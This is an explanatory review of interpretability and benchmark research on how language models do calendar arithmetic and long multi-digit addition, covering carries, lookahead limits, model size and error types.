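Separate states could make a calculation more precise. If the representation of Monday is a few degrees off, the rest of the network still processes it as Monday, so small errors don't build up. Gupta and colleagues found this tolerance in Llama and Mistral for changes in every direction they tested, whereas in the smaller GPT-2 XL it was clearest for changes along the circle. Model size could explain this difference, but GPT-2 XL is also much older and was trained differently.

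The circles themselves don't require a large model, since GPT-2 has them. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that probes built from waves could decode weekdays and months in every model tested. The researchers fitted each probe to all but one of the days or months and tested it on the one left out.

A regular wave doesn't guarantee a precise representation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of many kinds of language model, and even in classical word embeddings. But a linear classifier can read off a number's remainder from only some of these representations. This may be because individual numbers can stray too far from a wave that is strong on average. Training data, architecture, tokeniser and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) all affect whether the remainders are readable.

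### Llama adds months as numbers

Small networks trained only on modular addition use the Clock algorithm, with waves whose periods fit their modulus. *Arithmetic in the Wild* finds that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

The best evidence that Llama represents results in the same way across tasks comes from swapping them between tasks. The researchers located a small part of the residual stream (eight to 16 dimensions) that carries the result of each task at the last token. At layer 18, they copied this part from "6+8=" into a question about months. If Llama represents both results in the same way, it should answer February. Swaps from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this about matched Llama's normal accuracy.

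They also copied results in the other direction, from month prompts into addition prompts. If Llama computes "six months after August" as 8 + 6, inserting that result into an addition prompt should make it answer 14. In over 60% of swaps from months, Llama gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 makes sense if Llama is using base-10 waves, which have the same values at 14 and 114. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers when copied, so Llama had not yet wrapped 15 round to 3.

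At this stage, the researchers couldn't find a circle of months for the answer. Llama has a circle for the starting month, but a circle for the answer is reliably detectable only at the last token, in layers 22 to 25. This fits Engels and colleagues' intervention, since Llama can read the starting month from a circle and still add it as a number.

The calendar tasks also share neurons with ordinary addition. All 16 neurons that the researchers identified for months in layer 18, and all 15 for weekdays, are among the layer's 28 addition neurons. Switching off those 28 lowers accuracy by 44 percentage points on months and 51 on weekdays, for offsets of up to one cycle. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP lowers accuracy by only about three points on months and two on weekdays. But without the 28 neurons, Llama still gets about half of the hours problems right, compared with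 4% for guessing, so other parts of the model must contribute.

Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just these two moves probability from the right month to its neighbours, for instance from February to January and March. This is direct evidence that a component can make an answer more precise without changing the method. A larger model with better parity neurons could become more precise in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

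The account fits weekdays less well, because sums copied from weekday questions come out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. The researchers corrected for this in their experiments, but they don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Wrapping round

Llama is much more accurate when the sum doesn't go past the end of the cycle. The researchers counted Monday and January as 1 and used offsets of up to two cycles:

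| Task | Sum in the first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Llama is less accurate when the answer falls in the next year. For offsets of 12 months or less, it gets all 66 problems that stay within the year right, and about 52 of the 78 that continue into the next one. If Llama solved these problems only by rotating around a circle of months, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Larger offsets could explain some of the overall drop, because a phrase like "twenty months after" is less common.

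In many of these errors, Llama adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, it can compute 30 but fail to convert it to June. When Llama gives the wrong month, copying its internal result into an addition prompt still produces the right sum 63% of the time.

However, the wording of the question makes a large difference. On the same 144 combinations of month and offset, Llama 3 8B got 143 right with Engels and colleagues' wording, while Llama-3.1-8B got about 118 right in the newer study. On the 49 weekday problems, Llama 3 8B got 29 right and Llama-3.1-8B got 45. Wording may not explain all of these differences, because the models are slightly different versions and Engels and colleagues only compared the scores of valid answers. But wording alone can have a larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B gets just 19% of the month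 problems right when the question asks for a pregnant woman's due date.

Llama 3 8B answered 143 problems correctly, including at least 77 of the 78 that cross into a new year. Wrapping round is therefore not always hard for a model of this size, so the errors in the newer study are weak evidence against a circle. The swaps between tasks are much stronger evidence, though the researchers tried them with only one wording per task.

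Llama-3.1-8B does badly on explicit questions such as "What is (8+9) mod 12?", even though it can add nine months to August. Engels and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral failed at plain modular addition. So the same addition works for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, but the modular correction seems to be specific to calendar problems.

One possible explanation is that Llama memorised that 13 means January, 14 means February and so on, with less training on the higher entries. It could also subtract 12 in some way that explicit modular questions don't trigger. *Arithmetic in the Wild* leaves this step for future work.

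### Comparing models of different sizes

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how small and large language models do the modular arithmetic they learn from ordinary text. The OLMo experiment used invented tokens, so it can't show whether larger models are better at reusing ordinary addition for months and days. The evidence for that reuse comes only from Llama-3.1-8B, so even Mistral, which is nearly the same size, might use another method.

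The closest thing to a comparison across model sizes is Engels and colleagues' result for GPT-2. They found the circles in GPT-2 small, which has roughly one-sixtieth as many parameters as Llama 3 8B or Mistral. GPT-2 represents days and months in an orderly way but does no better than guessing when it has to add to them. It may lack a working method rather than a sharper circle. However, it was also trained on far less text than Llama 3, so its failure can't be attributed to size alone.

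Repeating the swaps on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters would be more informative. If a small model's sums were often one or two off when copied into an addition prompt, its addition would be imprecise. If the sums were right but the months were wrong, the model could add but not make the correction. If the swaps produced no sensible numbers, that would suggest the small model uses a different method.

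## Do larger models add longer numbers reliably?

In tests on models released up to 2025, larger models usually added long numbers more accurately than smaller ones from the same family, but even the strongest made errors. Short sums no longer distinguish the models, since both 18L and Haiku get nearly all two-digit sums right, and *Modular Arithmetic* reports 100% accuracy for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on its set of simple additions. Models do make errors on longer sums, and where these errors occur gives some evidence on whether a larger model has a more general method or a more precise version of the same one.

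### A carry that starts at the last digit

People add in columns from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. To write the first digit of 4999+5001, it has to compute whether a carry from the last column reaches the front. The answer is 10000, while 4999+5000 is 9999, so a change of one in the last digit changes every digit of the answer.

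Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and looks only at the column it is writing and the next one to the right. For 4999+5001, it has this information:

| Digit to write | Sum of its column | Sum of the next column | Carry | Possible digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousands | 0 | 9 | unknown | none or 1 |
| Thousands | 9 | 9 | unknown | 9 or 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | unknown | 9 or 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
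| Units | 10 | – | – | 0 |

The model has to guess three times. If each guess were an independent coin toss, it would be right one time in eight. If it kept the later digits consistent with its first guess, it would be right half the time.

Looking one digit ahead is enough for most sums. It fails only when the next column adds up to exactly nine, because the carry then depends on columns further to the right. Two random digits add up to nine in 10% of cases.

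### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that pretrained language models add in this way whatever their size. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time, on three-digit sums. In three sets of 100 problems, the middle column settles whether a carry reaches the hundreds. In two harder sets, the middle digits add up to nine, so the last column settles it. The models wrote the first digit correctly this often:

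| Model | Three easier sets | Middle column 9, carry arrives (246+155) | Middle column 9, no carry (256+142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 96–99% | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99–100% | 94% | 80% |

The errors fall where the theory predicts, but the scores are too high for a strict limit of one digit. A model that used no information from the last column would respond the same way to both of the harder sets, so its scores on them would add up to 100%. For example, if it predicted a carry 70% of the time, it would score 70% on one set and 30% on the other. The two scores add up to 143% for Gemma-2-2B, 148% for Mistral-7B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. So all three models use some information from the last column, and the larger Gemma uses more of it than the smaller one.

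Baeumel and colleagues also probed the residual stream while the model was generating the first digit. In the models that generate answers digit by digit, a linear probe identified the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. They took this as a sign that the models ignore the last column. However, a model could represent whether that column produces a carry without representing its digit. Even perfect information about the carry would let a probe identify the digit only about 19% of the time, so the low accuracy doesn't rule this out.

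A rough estimate of the sum's size, like the one in Haiku, could explain the scores on the harder sets. The answers there lie just below a multiple of 100, such as 398, or just above one, such as 401. Suppose the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, and the last digits are random. The expected scores are then:

| $s$ | Carry arrives | No carry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 73% |
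| 2 | 86% | 87% |

The first row is close to the average scores of Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and the second is close to the average score of Gemma-2-9B. The larger Gemma could therefore be using the same method with a more precise estimate. An error that Baeumel and colleagues describe also fits this explanation. After wrongly starting the answer to 256+142 with a 4, models tend to finish with 400, which is near the true answer of 398, even though the last digits, 6 and 2, add up to 8.

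This calculation only shows that the explanation is possible. Anyone with access to the models could test it by sorting the errors by last digit. An imprecise size estimate should fail mostly on answers such as 399 and 400, while a blind guess should fail just as often on 391 and 408.

The evidence from a much larger model is harder to interpret. Llama 3 writes three digits per token, so Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, in which a carry may pass from the second token of the answer to the first. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries and 67% of those with a carry directly from the hundreds. When the carry started in the tens and passed through a hundreds column adding up to nine, accuracy was 48%.

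That drop is consistent with a short lookahead. But the model also got the first digit wrong in 30% of the sums without carries, such as 111234+111514, so it has other problems with this task. The tests also included no matching set in which the hundreds digits add up to nine and no carry arrives, so we can't tell from the scores whether Llama-3-70B is guessing blindly.

Adding more than two numbers makes the problem worse, because carries can be larger than one. In 186+261+198+256, the tens add up to 28 and the units can contribute a carry of 0 to 3, so the carry to the hundreds is 2 or 3. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that looking one digit ahead, and guessing at random when that doesn't determine the carry, gives the right first digit in 97.4% of sums of two numbers, 87.8% of sums of four and 54% of sums of eleven. The measured accuracies of Gemma and Mistral closely match the calculated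 values for shorter sums, but fall below them for sums of eight or more numbers.

Gemma-2-9B adds two numbers with 98.8% accuracy, which is above the curve they call an upper bound. The calculation assumes that every column sum is equally likely and that a guess is right half the time. With random digits, a model that knew which carries are common could get about 95% of four-number sums right while still looking only one digit ahead.

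An intervention gives more direct evidence of how a carry from the neighboring column reaches the digit being written. Baeumel and colleagues copied the activity of the tens-digit neurons in layers 28 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B from 347+482, where the tens produce a carry, into 347+231, where they don't. The probability of the original first digit, 5, fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6, the digit a carry would give, rose by about 49. Those neurons therefore provide information about the tens column when the model writes the hundreds digit, but the experiment can't rule out a second route for information from columns further right.

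### Small transformers that add exactly

Small transformers can learn to pass a carry through many columns. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained models to add, subtract or do both, one digit at a time. Of the 46 models in the paper's latest version, 29 are more than 99.99% accurate, on numbers of up to 13 digits. They have about 10 million parameters each, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma-2-2B.

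The accurate models sort each column into one of three states. If its digits add up to ten or more, it definitely produces a carry. If they add up to eight or less, it definitely doesn't. If they add up to nine, it produces a carry only if it receives one. With $t_n$ for the sum of the digits in column $n$ and $c_n$ for the carry it produces, the rule is

$$c_n=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_n\ge 10\\ c_{n-1} & \text{if } t_n=9\\ 0 & \text{if } t_n\le 8\end{cases}$$

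and no carry enters the last column. In 4999+5001, the last column adds up to ten and produces a carry. The other three add up to nine, so each passes the carry on, and the first digit of the answer is 1. In 4999+5000, all four columns add up to nine and there is no carry to pass on, so the answer is 9999.

Attention heads in the first layer compute the state of each column, mostly before the model starts its answer. MLPs then combine the states. Quirke and colleagues examined four models closely, and when they copied the relevant activations from one sum into another, the answers changed as the rule predicts.

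They also varied the carry signal gradually from "no carry" to "carry". The output stayed the same up to a point and then flipped. This sharp switch, like Llama's separate states for weekdays, makes the models tolerant of small errors in the signal.

Only some kinds of extra size changed what these networks could do. A one-layer model got about 12,600 of a million five-digit sums wrong because it could pass a carry across two digits but not three or more. A two-layer model with the same number of heads per layer made no errors in a million sums. Adding heads to the single layer didn't solve the problem, and neither did more training on difficult carries or a second layer with only two heads. The second layer brought a more general method, which sharper components in the first layer might not have provided.

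The training data also made a difference. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums. A carry passes through all five columns in only 0.002% of five-digit additions, so Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of the training examples to include more of the difficult cases. A large language model trained on ordinary text might have enough layers for the exact method but too few such examples to learn it.

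Quirke and colleagues trained separate models to add numbers of different lengths, and each model is exact only at the length it was trained on. Their results therefore don't show that one network can add numbers of any length. In models for longer numbers, the internal signals for "carry" and "no carry" are closer together, so precision could become a problem again even though the method stays the same. The researchers don't claim that their findings transfer to large language models.

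Several of the models that both add and subtract began as addition models. In one example, 42 of the original model's 48 components still help with addition, and 40 of them help with subtractions whose answer is positive. Large language models don't always do both operations equally well. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B gets almost 100% of additions right but only about 57% of subtractions. OLMo-2-32B, with four times as many parameters, gets over 99% of additions and about 56% of subtractions right.

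### Longer numbers in three model families

Comparisons within families show a clearer benefit of size. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested 12 models on sums of two whole numbers up to about $2^{64}$, which has 20 digits. They also replaced the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols, to check whether the models could apply the same rules to a new notation:

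| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 83.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |

The larger model does better with digits in every family, but Qwen2.5-7B outperforms Llama-3.1-70B, which is ten times its size. An earlier study, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), also found a larger difference between families than between sizes. LLaMA-2 13B represented numbers no more accurately than the 7B version, while Mistral-7B did better than both.

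Training can also have as much effect as size. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sums, its accuracy with digits rose from 83.0% to 97.2%, slightly above that of the 72B model without this training, but its accuracy with symbols fell to zero.

Yan and colleagues argue that the way accuracy changes with number length shows that the models lack general rules. In many of their models, accuracy drops for numbers of four to six digits and recovers for eight to ten. If a system repeated the same procedure for every digit, its accuracy should stay the same or fall as the numbers get longer.

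Their detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B fit repetition fairly well, though. Accuracy falls from 99.6% at two digits to 79% at nine, stays there until thirteen, and is 58% at twenty. An independent 2.5% chance of error on each digit would predict accuracy to within about ten points at every length. So this model could be repeating an unreliable step, although that wouldn't explain the plateau between nine and thirteen digits.

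### What the largest models get wrong

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested much longer sums in *AI-rithmetic*. They gave each model 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from one to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The models were GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, and Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

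Without code, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model as the numbers got longer. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. GPT-5 was among the more accurate and stayed above roughly 70% even at the longest lengths. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

Most of the wrong answers come from two kinds of error. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted. For 555555+123456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5555550+123456, or 5679006. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column's sum, including any carry it receives, is nine, or fails to carry when the sum is ten. These two kinds make up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's errors are close carry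 errors, while misalignment is more common for the other two models.

Misalignment errors are weak evidence about how precisely a model adds, because the model may be correctly adding digits that are out of line. Tokenisation seems to affect alignment. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and it is more accurate when the length is a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shift a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. Accuracy can therefore rise and fall with length even if the model adds each group in the same way.

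Close carries are more informative about precision. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple model in which every close carry has the same chance $p$ of going wrong, independently of the others. With $n$ close carries, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-p)^n$$

The prediction was tested on sums with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many the model handled correctly before its first error. It often nearly matched the results, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the last close carry, so the independence is only approximate.

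Noise could explain why errors cluster around nine and ten. Suppose a model represents each column's sum with a normally distributed error and carries whenever the noisy value is above 9.5. Sums of nine and ten are only 0.5 from the threshold, while eight and eleven are 1.5 away and almost never go wrong. About one column in five is a close carry, so 15 of them is typical of a 75-digit sum:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error at each close carry | 15-digit sums correct | 75-digit sums correct |
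|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.8% | 86% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 93% | 71% |
| 0.20 | 0.6% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 0.04% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Halving the noise raises accuracy on 75-digit sums from 48% to over 99% with the same method. If this kind of noise causes the carry errors, a modest gain in precision could remove most of them, though it wouldn't fix misalignment. Bie and colleagues doubt that scaling alone will solve addition.

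Limited lookahead also produces close carry errors, but it predicts different mistakes from the noise explanation. A column whose own digits add up to ten carries regardless of the digits to its right, so a model that looks one digit ahead should get it right. If the digits add up to nine, one digit of lookahead isn't enough to determine the carry. Under the noise explanation, both cases should fail equally often when the total, including any incoming carry, is ten. The published counts don't separate the two cases, but the models' answers would be enough to do so. Researchers would still have to intervene inside a model to find out which components transmit the noisy signal.

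### Swapping the numbers

A model that applies a rule for addition should give the same answer to $a+b$ and $b+a$. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, at its least random setting, got $a+b$ right but $b+a$ wrong for 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or about 15%.

Random slips would produce roughly this result, so it is not strong evidence against a general rule. A model that is right 83% of the time, and makes its errors independently in the two orders, would get the first right and the second wrong in $0.83\times0.17$, or 14%, of pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 25%, and the measured figure is 27%. These comparisons are rough because accuracy varies with length. Someone who knew column addition perfectly but sometimes miscounted would also fail the test.

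Size also has no consistent effect here. When Yan and colleagues sampled ten answers to each problem and counted only fairly consistent violations, the larger Qwen2.5 model had fewer than the smaller one, 812 compared with 3,961. The larger Llama 3.1 model had more than the smaller one, 4,546 compared with 3,232. The smaller Llama may have fewer violations because it gets both orders wrong more often, which doesn't count as a violation.

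Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits, in every combination of lengths. The model was more accurate when the longer number came first. The researchers then used activation patching to find the important attention heads for each combination. The heads fell into three broad groups, one for numbers of equal length, one for pairs with a single-digit number, and one for all other pairs.

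Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between algorithms as the task changes. But they patched only attention heads, because they assumed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts. In the models other researchers have studied, MLPs do most of the adding and attention mainly delivers the numbers. The model could therefore be using different heads for different lengths because it has to fetch digits from different places, and then adding them in the same way. They also studied only one model, so it's unknown whether a larger one would switch less.

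### Writing out the steps or using a tool

The test with unfamiliar symbols requires more than addition. A model has internal representations for the digit 7 but none that connect an arbitrary letter with the value seven, so it has to convert the letter first or work out the sum in some other way. Accuracy close to zero shows that the whole procedure doesn't carry over to the new notation, but the model may be failing at the conversion rather than the addition.

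Writing out the steps can help with both conversion and carries. A model that starts with the last column and writes down each result has the carry available for the next column, so it only has to add a few small numbers at a time.

Some results from Yan and colleagues suggest that training models to reason in text matters more than size here. They used another language model to judge whether each solution added the digits in each position correctly. On sums written with symbols, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.1% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.8%, while a version of the 8B model trained in step-by-step reasoning scored 39.6%. Its final answers may be much less accurate than that, because a comparable 7B reasoning model from the Qwen family got only 6.9% of the symbolic sums right.

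Asking for an explanation first didn't help as reliably. Qwen2.5-7B's score for adding digits in ordinary sums barely changed, at 71.5% compared with 71.4%. Giving the model written rules and worked examples lowered the score to between 33% and 48%. A model may need to practice a procedure before a description of it helps.

The results for frontier models don't cleanly separate answers given immediately from answers worked out step by step. Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before the visible answer, and the paper doesn't state how much reasoning they were allowed. The models' errors may therefore come from a long written calculation or a single pass through the network.

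Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was far more accurate than any model without it. It usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly, so they don't show how precisely the model's own components add.
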